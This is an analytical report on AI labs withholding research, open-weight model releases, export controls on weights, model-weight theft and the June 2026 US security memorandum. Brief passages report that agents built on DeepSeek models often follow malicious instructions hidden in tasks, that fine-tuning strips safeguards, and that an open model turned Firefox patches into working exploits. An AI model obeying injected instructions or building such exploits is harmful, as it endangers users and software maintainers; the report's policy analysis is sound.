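Some of the blocked papers contained no Google secrets. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that managers also held back work that showed Google's models performing worse than others, and work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. They reportedly worried that papers about rivals' weaknesses would look hostile. Withholding a training method keeps it from competitors and spies, but anyone with access to both models could repeat an unflattering comparison, so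 withholding one mainly protects Google's reputation.

DeepMind replied that it still shares a lot of research but acknowledged that its policy had changed. ITdaily traces the change to 2023, when Google merged DeepMind with its other AI laboratory, Google Brain, and began to put products first.

Delaying publication by six months can give a useful advantage. If the computing power needed for a given result halves every eight months, a rival whose methods are all six months behind needs about 1.7 times as much (2^(6/8) ≈ 1.7). Delaying a single paper gives a much smaller advantage, and none if somebody else publishes the idea first.

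The rules also make DeepMind less attractive to researchers. One told the *Financial Times* that being unable to publish is "a career killer", and some left for that reason. Money and morale probably matter more than the publication rules. When Fortune (2026) asked five current and former employees about a later series of departures, they mentioned cash offers from Meta and Microsoft, frustration with Google's position in the AI race, and the chance to own shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before those companies went public. Some researchers also complained that work on Gemini was displacing open-ended science.

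Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs the Norwegian start-up Iris.ai, feared that DeepMind would no longer release something like AlphaFold, its system for predicting the shapes of proteins, as readily. More than two million researchers have used AlphaFold2. DeepMind had already given some reason for this fear when it described AlphaFold 3 in *Nature* in May 2024 without releasing the code. After scientists protested, it released the code that November for non-commercial use.

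### Are companies publishing less?

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) counted papers on generative AI from five companies and six American universities between January 2020 and March 2025. It found some evidence of a general fall in output from 2023 to 2024, with a particularly steep one at Google DeepMind. This fall came after the merger but before the press reported the new rules. A fall across so many institutions may partly reflect gaps in the database, since the number of AI papers worldwide was still growing.

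DeepMind still published far more than its main American rivals. Strauss and colleagues credited each institution only for its share of a paper's authors, which gave DeepMind 969 papers, OpenAI 64 and Anthropic 62. OpenAI's total is about one a month, even with research posts on its website included.

Companies' share of the literature has fallen too. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) finds that the share of AI papers with industry funding rose from less than 2% in 2015 to more than 11% in 2020, and has since declined by 14%, presumably to just under 10%. Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, used language models to classify 56,800 papers from five leading conferences. The share with at least one author from industry peaked between 2018 and 2021. But the conferences grew from 1,206 papers in 2014 to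 12,026 in 2024, so companies could have a smaller share and still publish more papers than before.

Paper counts are also a poor measure of what companies keep back. Coakley and colleagues found that, since 2018, papers with industry authors have tended to document their experiments better than purely academic ones. They suggest that companies may now submit mostly work that no longer gives them a competitive advantage, and so can explain it fully.

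*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores AI developers out of 100 on how much they disclose about their models. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power and how people use their models after release. Part of the fall comes from changes to the index, which added harder questions about data and use and covered Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. Meta, which was in both editions, dropped from 60 to 31, according to Stanford HAI, though the new questions affected its score too.

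Start-ups publish even less. Xu (2026), in *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文* ("More than half of AI start-ups have never published a research paper"), reports that the Stanford scientist John Ioannidis and colleagues studied 317 private AI companies that had each been worth more than $1 billion and found that over half had never led a paper. OpenAI had about 4,500 employees, of whom only eight had led five or more papers. The study didn't count blog posts and technical reports, where many companies now announce their results, so it understates how much they disclose.

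Nur Ahmed, an AI researcher at the University of Arkansas, said papers are scarce because AI companies gain little by disclosing a technique, whereas a drug company can publish a discovery and still protect it with a patent. Mohamed Abdalla of the University of Alberta said the transformer had become a cautionary tale because Google patented parts of it and nobody paid to use them.

### What outsiders lose

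When companies hold papers back, academics lose methods they could have built on and may spend months rediscovering what a company already knows. Stanford HAI's directors add that students need to work in large teams to learn how to build leading models, and that universities lack the computing power, data and engineers for such teams. Semafor's *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* describes private research as slowing the exchange of ideas that once helped the field grow, though nobody has measured the slowdown.

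When companies withhold information, safety researchers outside them lose access to data more than to methods. Strauss and colleagues note that only the companies can see records of how people use a model, reports of safety incidents, the data used to adjust the model's behaviour and the results of internal tests. Outsiders have to rely on press reports and a few old collections of conversations. The companies' own research doesn't make up for this, since only 4% of their papers dealt with subjects such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion.

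Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI also sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish, because the findings might reveal trade secrets. The worry is reasonable, since someone who examines a model closely may learn how the company trained it. But a company with that much control could suppress an embarrassing result. It would be enough to let companies remove technical details while leaving evaluators free to publish their conclusions.

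Employees know the most about a model's problems, but their contracts may stop them from speaking about these problems. The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks* describes researchers at Google DeepMind who want to speak publicly about AI's dangers despite their confidentiality agreements.

Strauss and colleagues propose giving academics limited samples of usage data with privacy protections, and giving accredited auditors more data under confidentiality agreements. Regulators could demand the rest. None of this would require companies to publish their training methods, so they could keep those methods secret and still give safety researchers most of what they need.

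### The Chinese military and Llama

Meta took the opposite approach to Google by letting people download the weights of its Llama models. In June 2024 six Chinese researchers described using Llama to build ChatBIT, a tool for gathering intelligence and supporting military decisions. Two of their three institutions belonged to the Academy of Military Science, the Chinese army's main research body, according to a Reuters investigation carried by The Japan Times (2024).

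Chinese military researchers further trained a version of Llama with 13 billion weights on 100,000 military dialogues, according to The Decoder's *Chinese military adapts Meta's AI model despite licensing restrictions*. This kind of training needs only a small fraction of the computing power Meta used to train the original. Meta's terms prohibited military use, but the company had no practical way to stop it. RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore, makes the same point about the terms for Llama 3.

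Reports differ on whether the Chinese researchers used the first Llama or Llama 2. Meta released Llama 2 openly, but it had offered the first version only to approved researchers, and somebody leaked the weights online about a week later. If they used the first version, the case may illustrate poor security as much as open release.

It is also doubtful that ChatBIT helped the Chinese army much. Joelle Pineau, Meta's head of AI research at the time, pointed out that 100,000 dialogues are very little compared with the trillions of tokens used to train most models. She had an interest in playing the case down, but the researchers could have started from a Chinese model instead, because Alibaba and others had been releasing weights since 2023. William Hannas of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, said in Pakistan Today's *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* that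 he saw no way to keep China out because the best Chinese and American AI scientists worked together too closely.

A few days after the Reuters report, Meta announced that it would let American defence agencies and their contractors use Llama. The licence had previously banned military use, which restricted Americans who respected it but not the Chinese researchers who ignored it.

### What DeepSeek gave away

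Chinese companies soon became the main source of strong open-weight models. DeepSeek released the weights of V3 and R1 along with papers on how it built them. Moonshot, Z.ai and Alibaba also released strong models in 2025 and 2026.

The R1 paper described reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. DeepSeek used a method called GRPO, which it had first published in February 2024. The model attempts the same problem several times, and each attempt i receives a reward r. The method then compares that reward with the rest of the group:

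advantage of attempt i = (rᵢ − mean of r) / standard deviation of r

Suppose the model makes eight attempts and two are correct, with a correct answer scoring 1 and a wrong one 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. Each correct attempt gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, and training makes the steps in the correct attempts more likely. A common earlier method needed a second model, often as large as the first, to estimate the expected score of an attempt. GRPO uses the group's average instead, which saves memory and computing power.

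DeepSeek also described two approaches that had not worked for it, rewarding individual steps of reasoning and searching through many possible continuations. Rivals normally learn about such failures only by hiring someone who knows about them.

DeepSeek withheld its training data and much of its training code, and Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, started a project called Open-R1 to reconstruct what was missing. Other Chinese companies withhold the weights of some models. Alibaba publishes the weights of many Qwen models, but it offered Qwen3-Max, a larger one, only through its own service.

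Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that secrecy gives a company only a temporary advantage over its rivals, and that DeepSeek's real protection was the know-how its staff had built up. He also expected publishing to attract talented people, which fits the complaints from DeepMind. *The Information* later reported that DeepSeek's parent company was holding some employees' passports. If so, the company was releasing its weights openly while restricting the travel of people who knew how to build its next models.

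### The American rule on weights

In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration announced the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. Most of it concerned chips, but it also put model weights on the export control list for the first time. The new entry covered closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ calculations. Companies would have needed a licence to send those weights abroad, with exceptions for firms based in the United States and certain allied countries.

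Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations to train and DeepSeek-V3 about 3 × 10²⁴, so the threshold was roughly five times GPT-4's total and 30 times DeepSeek-V3's. The threshold might still have missed some of the most valuable models. Epoch AI's estimates, which it labels speculative, put xAI's Grok 4 well above it at 5 × 10²⁶ but GPT-5 below it at 6.6 × 10²⁵. A threshold based on computing power becomes less useful as better methods let companies build more capable models with the same amount.

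The rule exempted open-weight models of any size. Officials judged that the benefits of open release outweighed the risks for the time being, partly because the best open models were weaker than the best closed ones. Export rules generally don't apply to published information anyway. An American company would therefore have needed a licence to send its weights to one customer in India, but not to post them online, where anyone could download them, including the Chinese army. Few companies would give away such an expensive model to avoid applying for a licence, so the gap mattered less in practice than it might seem.

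On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the framework and not enforce it. The department said the framework would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by treating them as second-class partners. It objected mainly to the limits on chips, so we can infer little from the decision about whether the Trump administration thought weights needed protection.

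The US government went further than exempting open models in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, which encouraged companies to develop them. The plan argued that open models could become worldwide standards in business and research, and that the United States therefore needed leading ones based on American values. It left developers to decide whether to release their models openly. It also called for better protection of American AI companies against spies and insiders, which is compatible with support for open models if companies choose what to publish and protect the rest.

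In August 2026 the White House published the next major document, a national security strategy for science and technology that named 15 critical areas. The Next Web's *White House tech strategy leaves open-weight AI off its critical list* reports that the entry for AI had 12 subfields, none of them open-weight models. Patrick Tucker of the news site Nextgov called this a huge oversight that favoured a few well-connected companies. But the White House describes the strategy's lists as illustrative and still has to produce a more detailed plan for AI, so the omission is weak evidence that the government has changed its mind.

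### The value of a secret when a free model is close behind

If a rival can download a good model for free, stealing a company's secret weights arguably gains it only the advantage those weights have over the best free model. That advantage disappears when the free model catches up.

Epoch AI estimated that lead at four months by averaging daily comparisons from 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, it took the best open-weight model and found the last date on which the best closed model was not clearly better. It counted the two as level if the open model scored higher in at least 5% of repeated samples of the test data. If the open model must score higher outright, the average lag grows to six months.

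Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, for example, scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index when it came out in April 2026, slightly above OpenAI's GPT-5 from August 2025 (150.0) but below Google's Gemini 3 Pro from November 2025 (153.5).

How far open-weight models lag behind the frontier depends on the skill and the test. In August 2026 the British government's AI safety institute estimated the lag at four to seven months for hacking (Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026)). Epoch AI's estimate in October was six to seven months. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, separates public tests from private ones, whose questions developers cannot see.

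| Measured by | Test | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General index of many tests | 4 months (6 on the stricter definition) |
| British AI safety institute, August 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Judging furniture assembly from photos | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public tests | 4–6 months |
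| *How far behind are open models?* | Private tests | 8–10 months |

The private tests are probably the better guide, because developers can tune a model to do well on public ones. All the figures may also be too low, since companies do not always release their best models and an insider might be able to steal an unreleased one.

Suppose a spy needs three months to steal a model's weights and get the model running. If open-weight models take four months to match the stolen one, the spy's employer gets a one-month advantage over anyone relying on downloads; if they take nine months, the advantage lasts six. A company could therefore justify much stricter security for a model whose abilities open-weight models are slow to match.

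The argument works less well for training methods, because a free model does not necessarily reveal how its developer trained it. A short lead also does not mean that companies can relax their security, because the lead might be longer if rivals learned less through distillation, hiring and theft, and it would shrink further if every company stopped guarding its models.

Even a short lead can matter in hacking. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for about $1,000 each. Firefox's developers publish corrected code before users receive the update, and the model could identify the flaw from the correction. A more capable stolen model might find flaws that nobody has begun to fix, and a few months would be plenty of time to use them.

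### Does openness help the side that publishes?

Supporters of openness argue that it speeds up the publisher's own research and leads others to build on its technology. The second effect is easier to see. Michael Schiffer, a senior fellow at the Center for American Progress, wrote in August 2026 that Chinese models had accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face over the previous year, and that developers had made more than 200,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen. Downloads are a rough measure of use, because one company may download a file many times for automated tests, while another downloads it once and serves a million customers. But the number of variants suggests that Qwen has become a common starting point.

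These users probably help Alibaba by finding faults, writing compatible software and training engineers whom it might later hire. It is harder to show that they improve its next model. Publishing also helps competitors. The American institute behind Olmo 3, for instance, trained its model with a version of GRPO. The Corson panel expected the leading country to make better use of shared knowledge than its rival, but neither the United States nor China can count on that now.

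The evidence that openness helps scrutiny is firmer. Coakley and colleagues cite an earlier study in which researchers could reproduce the results of six out of seven papers that shared both code and data, but only five out of 15 that shared data alone. These samples are tiny, but the difference is what one would expect. Open weights also let anyone with enough computing power look for weaknesses in a model, or repeat other people's tests, without its developer's permission. In 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that AI agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions hidden in their tasks.

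CFG's *Beyond the binary*, a report from a European think tank, explains the main objection to releasing weights, which is that nobody can recall them. Users can also remove a model's safeguards by training it a little further, and may weaken them by accident even when adjusting it for something harmless. A closed model is easier to withdraw than an open one such as Kimi K2.6, which no government could have switched off for everyone. In June 2026 the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its new closed models, Fable and Mythos, and Anthropic switched them off for all users.

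There is less evidence of actual harm. When CFG published its 2025 report, nobody had seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models. ChatBIT also posed little threat. The Firefox result is more worrying because the researchers used a model that anyone can download, but they were demonstrating what was possible, not describing a real attack.

CFG proposes that developers release weights in stages, and only when tests show that they can manage the risks. It recognises that one company can withhold a model as too dangerous while another releases the weights of a similar one. It compares Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic kept closed and thought might help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, with DeepSeek's updated R1. CFG says R1 was more capable on combined benchmarks. Epoch AI's index puts R1 slightly behind, at 142.2 to 143.4, but the scores are close enough to call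 the models similar. DeepSeek is a Chinese company, so strict American rules for open weights would not have kept R1 off the internet.

Whether a release helps rivals therefore depends mostly on what they can already download. When OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, the model scored 140.8, below both R1 and a Qwen model that Alibaba had released in July. Chinese companies gained little from it, but American firms gained a domestic alternative. OpenAI would have given away much more by publishing the weights of GPT-5, which it released two days later as a closed model.

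Meta has since become more cautious as well. In April 2026 it released Muse Spark, a strong new model, only through its own service. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) judged that GLM-5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 could do many of the programming tasks that had made Anthropic's business so large. Companies that sell access to closed models now compete with free ones that are good enough for much of the same work, so they have a commercial reason to guard whatever lead they still have.

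## Government help for private AI companies: the June 2026 memorandum

AI companies hold most of the secrets, but the government knows more about who is trying to steal them. Intelligence agencies can intercept foreign communications, recognise a hacking group's tools and find out whether a job applicant has met known spies. Companies can do little of this, and they usually decide for themselves whether to tell the government about a theft.

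According to a *New York Times* report of July 2024, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and copied details of the company's technology from a forum where employees discussed their work. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI built and stored its models. Executives told the staff and the board in April 2023, but not the public, because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They didn't tell the FBI either, because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

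They may have been right, but a company is badly placed to judge, because state hackers try to look like ordinary criminals. The FBI could have compared the intruder's servers and methods with those from other cases. The forum was also a good target, because researchers explaining their methods to one another produce the short, portable ideas that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider hardest to guard.

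### What section 4(c) offers

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), whose main purpose is to get the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. Section 4(c) gave the secretaries of war and energy, the director of national intelligence and the director of the NSA 120 days, until 3 October, to develop partnerships with "willing" AI companies. These partnerships are meant to secure the most advanced American AI, including against "malicious distillation attacks".

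Companies can therefore refuse, and the law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) describes the arrangement as voluntary. The agencies must develop partnerships, but the section lists only what these "may include", so an agency could comply with little more than an occasional briefing.

The list begins with threat intelligence, meaning warnings about particular hackers, front companies or recruiters. The September advisory on distillation made some of this public. A partnership could provide more detail, but only people with security clearances can read classified warnings, and an agency might withhold the most useful details to protect its sources.

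Agencies may also hold joint "AI red-team exercises", in which experts play the attacker. The memorandum doesn't define the term. AI companies often use it for attempts to trick a model into misbehaving, but exercises of that kind would do little to stop spies. Having NSA hackers try to steal a company's weights would be more valuable, since no company can hire a private team as capable as a hostile state's.

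Joint security research covers work that companies cannot do alone and would probably need to reach RAND's highest security levels. Help securing data centres would mainly protect model weights. Companies could also get technical support similar to that for defence contractors. The NSA gives contractors free services, such as blocking connections to known malicious websites and scanning for weaknesses visible from the internet. A start-up with 200 employees might need such services, though Google probably does not.

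Section 4(c) gives no task to the FBI, which investigates espionage inside the United States and would have handled the OpenAI intrusion. The director of national intelligence can involve the bureau, and the agencies are supposed to coordinate "when practicable". Still, a company with a suspicious employee might reasonably be unsure which of the four partners to call.

Two months after the deadline, IANS still described the partnerships only as something Trump had ordered, and named no company that had joined one. This is weak evidence that none had joined, because agencies and companies may both prefer to keep such arrangements quiet.

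### Help with vetting

Help with vetting staff could do the most good and the most harm. A company can check a candidate's degrees and criminal record, but it can't find out whether a foreign intelligence officer has been in touch with them. Linwei Ding's case showed that one check at hiring wouldn't be enough, so agencies would have to keep checking people for as long as they worked at the company.

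The memorandum sets no standard of evidence for this help and provides no appeal. If an agency tells a company that it has "some concerns" about one of two equally good candidates, the company will almost certainly hire the other, and the rejected candidate may never learn why. But if the government refuses a security clearance to a defence contractor's employee, it normally has to give reasons, and the employee can contest them. The voluntary scheme could therefore treat individuals less fairly than the compulsory clearance system.

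A company that acted on many warnings about Chinese engineers could also face a discrimination suit without being able to show the court its evidence. Federal law lets employers reject people who fail an official security requirement, but that exception may not cover informal warnings given under a voluntary partnership.

### What the state demands of defence contractors

Companies that work with the government's own secrets have less choice. A company that needs classified information for a contract must first obtain a facility clearance, for which an agency or an existing contractor has to sponsor it. Officials then examine its owners and any foreign influence over it. They would examine investments such as those OpenAI and Anthropic have taken from Gulf state funds. Employees who handle the information need personal clearances, and the company must run a programme to detect insider threats.

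| | Partnership under section 4(c) | Cleared defence contractor |
|---|---|---|
| What it protects | The company's own technology | The government's classified information |
| Who takes part | Companies that want to | Companies that need the information for a contract |
| Vetting of staff | Agencies may help | Required for access, and ordinarily open only to citizens |
| Reports of suspicious contacts | Voluntary | Required |
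| Inspection | Not mentioned | Yearly self-inspection and government reviews |
| Penalty for poor security | None | Loss of the clearance and possibly the contract |

Contractors must also report suspected espionage to the FBI, so executives at a cleared company who found a hacker in their classified files could not have decided, as OpenAI did, not to report it. These rules don't guarantee security, since foreign spies still took parts of the F-35 fighter's design from contractors.

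The duty to report is probably the most useful part for AI. IANS puts the number of suspicious-contact reports in fiscal 2025 at more than 22,000, and officials identified about one attempt to get sensitive information for every eight reports. Most reports don't reveal an attempt, but officials who see all of them can notice when the same person approaches three companies. If AI companies agreed to make similar reports in return for government help, officials would learn more about the threat and the companies would lose very little.

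Extending the contractor rules to AI companies would be harder, because the rules protect only classified information and a company's own weights are not classified. Google could hold a facility clearance for one project and still guard its leading models however it liked. Section 5(e) of the memorandum orders basic AI security practices for government agencies, and Crowell & Moring expect its general principles to be written into contracts. A contract could require a supplier to secure the copy of a model it installs at the Pentagon, but might not cover the supplier's next model, which spies would want more.

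The administration imposes conditions on private companies when it gives them part of the state's work. Steptoe's *Cyber Offensive* describes a separate memorandum on operations against foreign cybercriminals, under which participating companies must pass rigorous vetting, have secure premises and submit staff to background checks. They may also have to post a bond of at least $1 million, which they forfeit if they break the contract. Section 4(c) contains nothing comparable, presumably because companies would have little reason to join if they had to post a bond to receive help.

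### One enforcement body closes and another opens

The government also helps companies by prosecuting thieves. In early 2023 the Biden administration created the Disruptive Technology Strike Force for this purpose. According to the Department of Justice's *Justice and Commerce Departments Announce Creation of Disruptive Technology Strike Force*, the strike force brought together export officials, the FBI, Homeland Security investigators and prosecutors from 14 offices in 12 regions. It focused on illegal exports of advanced technology, including AI, but was also supposed to build partnerships with companies.

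The strike force avoided the China Initiative's worst mistake in its first five cases, none of which involved academics, as the American Institute of Physics (AIP) pointed out. Officials spoke of foreign adversaries when they announced those cases, but Orrick's *Disruptive Technology Strike Force* (2023) notes that none included an economic espionage charge. Two alleged ordinary trade secret theft. By the end of 2024 the strike force had brought 25 criminal cases.

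The Trump administration has since disbanded the strike force, according to six people who spoke to the *New York Times*, but it is unclear when. In February 2025 Attorney General Pam Bondi scaled back several national security programmes and moved resources towards drug cartels and international gangs, as Jenner & Block's *Bondi DOJ Pivots on Approach to National Security Enforcement* explains. But a 2026 client alert, Steptoe's *FBI Warns of Evolving Tactics in Trade Secret Theft and Economic Espionage*, still referred to the strike force as active. If it had already closed by then, the firm's specialist lawyers were apparently unaware of it.

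Prosecutors can still bring the same charges, and they took Ding to trial in January 2026. A White House official told the *Times* that the administration had taken "a series of enforcement, counterintelligence and policy actions" to protect American technology. Coordination is more likely to suffer, because an export official who notices an odd shipment and a prosecutor investigating the buyer now have one fewer reason to talk to each other.

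On 5 November 2026 the Justice Department set up a Super Intelligence Task Force, named after the Trump administration's new official term for AI. J News Network's *Justice Department Launches Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) lists the task force's targets as foreign state actors, international criminal groups, and people or companies that use AI for fraud or other crimes. Dille's *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (2026) adds that the task force coordinates criminal and civil enforcement.

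The task force is also supposed to safeguard AI technology, but its early work has been about how companies behave. On 3 December the Department of Justice (2026) announced guidance on how prosecutors will judge compliance programmes at companies that develop or use AI. Stephen Weiss, who co-chairs the task force, asked companies to limit what their AI agents may do, monitor the effects and welcome independent testing. These requests are sensible but have little to do with theft. They may even discourage companies from reporting it, because a company that calls in the FBI after an intrusion also shows the Justice Department how poor its controls were.

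### The September accord

Executives of major AI companies signed an accord with Trump on 29 September. Xinhua's *Trump announces new federal task force to coordinate AI efforts* (2026) describes it as a voluntary accord that called for stronger internal controls and reviews of AI models. Reuters reported in December that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

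Those standards could do more to prevent espionage than section 4(c) if they cover matters such as who may copy weights and how long a company keeps its access logs. An auditor who had checked whether anyone at Google read its file-transfer logs might have exposed Ding a year earlier. But internal controls can also mean controls on what the model does, and an auditor hired to check those might never examine the company's security against theft.

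In October, Trump also created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal work on AI, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported that the force adopted its charter in mid-October. Clayton is also one of the four officials responsible for the partnerships, so he is well placed to connect the two efforts, though he has many other duties because the force also deals with consumers, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure.

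### Proposals for state control

Leopold Aschenbrenner thinks voluntary help falls far short of what is needed. He worked at OpenAI during the 2023 intrusion and afterwards warned its board that the company was doing too little to stop China and other states from stealing its secrets. OpenAI dismissed him in 2024, saying he had leaked information, but he considered the dismissal political.

In June 2024 he published *Situational Awareness*, a long essay on the future of AI, arguing that no private company could hold off a determined foreign state by itself. He wanted data centres cut off from the internet and guarded like military bases, researchers working in shielded rooms, and staff intensely vetted and monitored. He expected the government to take charge of the most advanced work by about 2027 or 2028, possibly through an arrangement like the one it has with large defence contractors.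 That November a commission that advises Congress on China went further and recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project.

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued against such a project in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They thought China would respond if the United States tried to build a decisive advantage. It might hack or sabotage the project or, in the extreme case, attack the data centres. They expected the great powers to deter one another through the threat of sabotage, and wanted security measures to keep weights from terrorists and other rogue actors.

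The two sides disagree about whether rivals should know what the United States is building. Aschenbrenner wants them to know as little as possible. Deterrence by sabotage works only if each side can discover the other's projects, so near-perfect secrecy would make it less stable. But large data centres are hard to hide, and a project could keep its training methods secret without concealing its existence. Strong protection for methods is therefore easier to reconcile with deterrence than a crash programme at a guarded site.

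Both arguments assume that AI will soon give some state decisive power. A few months' lead could then be worth almost any disruption. If progress is more gradual, Aschenbrenner's measures look much too expensive, because the lead they protect could disappear before the buildings are complete.

### What the Manhattan Project protected

The Manhattan Project shows that state control does not guarantee protection against spying. The army ran it in great secrecy during wartime, but according to *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, spies still passed about 10,000 pages of technical material to the Soviet Union. Klaus Fuchs and Ted Hall both handed over the design of the plutonium bomb. Hall, a physicist, had offered his services to the Soviets when he was 19. With two sources, Soviet scientists could be more confident that the design was not a trap. Other spies supplied plans of the Oak Ridge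 uranium plant and a tiny sample of enriched uranium.

Stricter rules on nationality would have kept Fuchs, a German refugee whom Britain had vetted, out of the Manhattan Project, but they would also have excluded several of the refugees it most needed and would not have stopped Hall, who came from New York. Both men acted mainly out of political conviction, which is hard to detect in a background check. The project also had to hire the physicists it could get, and several agencies shared the job of catching spies. Investigators identified Fuchs only in 1949, years after he had given away the bomb's design.

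The government also published some of the information itself. Five days after the bombing of Hiroshima, it released an official history, the Smyth Report, partly to make clear what people could and couldn't discuss. Soviet engineers used the report as a checklist and a textbook.

This record doesn't mean the secrecy was useless. Germany seems to have learned very little about the project, and a private company with thousands of visitors would probably have lost more secrets than the army did. The spies' help was also limited, since *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* concludes that the Soviet Union would have built a bomb within a few years without it.

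But those few years may have mattered, and the reason is relevant to AI. The Western allies had tried to buy up the world's best uranium ore. The Soviets' poorer ore made it slow and expensive to produce the enriched uranium for a simple bomb. The ore was good enough for making plutonium, but a plutonium bomb needs a much more complicated design, which the spies provided. Losing the design therefore made the allies' control of the best ore less effective.

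The United States is now trying to limit China's supply of AI chips. Stolen methods would let China do more with the chips it has, so protecting methods makes chip controls more effective. The comparison with the bomb is limited, though, because a bomb design stayed valuable for years, while a training method may be out of date or public within months. Copying an AI company also takes much more than stealing its methods, because the copier needs researchers who can keep finding new ones as the stolen ones age.

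### The price of closer ties

If the government required clearances for work on leading models, many of the Chinese researchers who now do it could not continue. Some are American citizens and could apply, though family in China can make approval slow or unlikely. The rest would have to do less sensitive work or leave, perhaps for a Chinese company. Section 4(c) avoids this by helping with vetting without requiring citizenship.

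Closer ties could also reduce outside scrutiny. In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Vinh Nguyen, a former NSA official, explains that the Biden administration sent the testing of leading models through a civilian standards body, whereas the new policy moves it into the national security agencies. Under section 5(f), White House officials review the agencies' testing methods before publication, "where appropriate". Some tests need to be secret, such as those that check whether a model can help with nuclear weapons. But outside researchers could examine the government's 2025 findings on DeepSeek's weaknesses only because the government published them, and they cannot correct a mistake in a classified result. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* warns that secrecy may make AI more dangerous by making it harder to understand. It also finds that the Manhattan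 Project's leaders put avoiding political oversight ahead of preventing espionage.

Companies that rely on the government for security may find it harder to refuse its other demands. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company insisted on barring its model from lethal autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The memorandum requires that no company be able to disable or substantially change a military AI system without the government's approval. Under section 3(b), agencies are to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, asks how the country would benefit from losing the talent and technology of a leading AI company. He also doubts that people will trust this White House to apply its rules on accountability.

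Section 3(b) lets agencies make exceptions of up to a year, including for sharing threat intelligence. Officials evidently expected they might want to warn a company they had otherwise cut off. It would be better if agencies could share such warnings without an exception, since a foreign state that stole Anthropic's weights would gain as much whether or not Anthropic had a Pentagon contract.

The memorandum also orders officials to begin setting up a reserve of AI experts from outside government who would help with national security problems when needed. Crowell & Moring ask on what terms the government would use private companies' staff and confidential knowledge, and whether joining will become an informal condition of doing business with the Pentagon. An engineer who spends a month advising the NSA brings knowledge of their employer's training methods. If the reserve draws people from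 rival companies, each company will want to know which competitors' staff are taking part.
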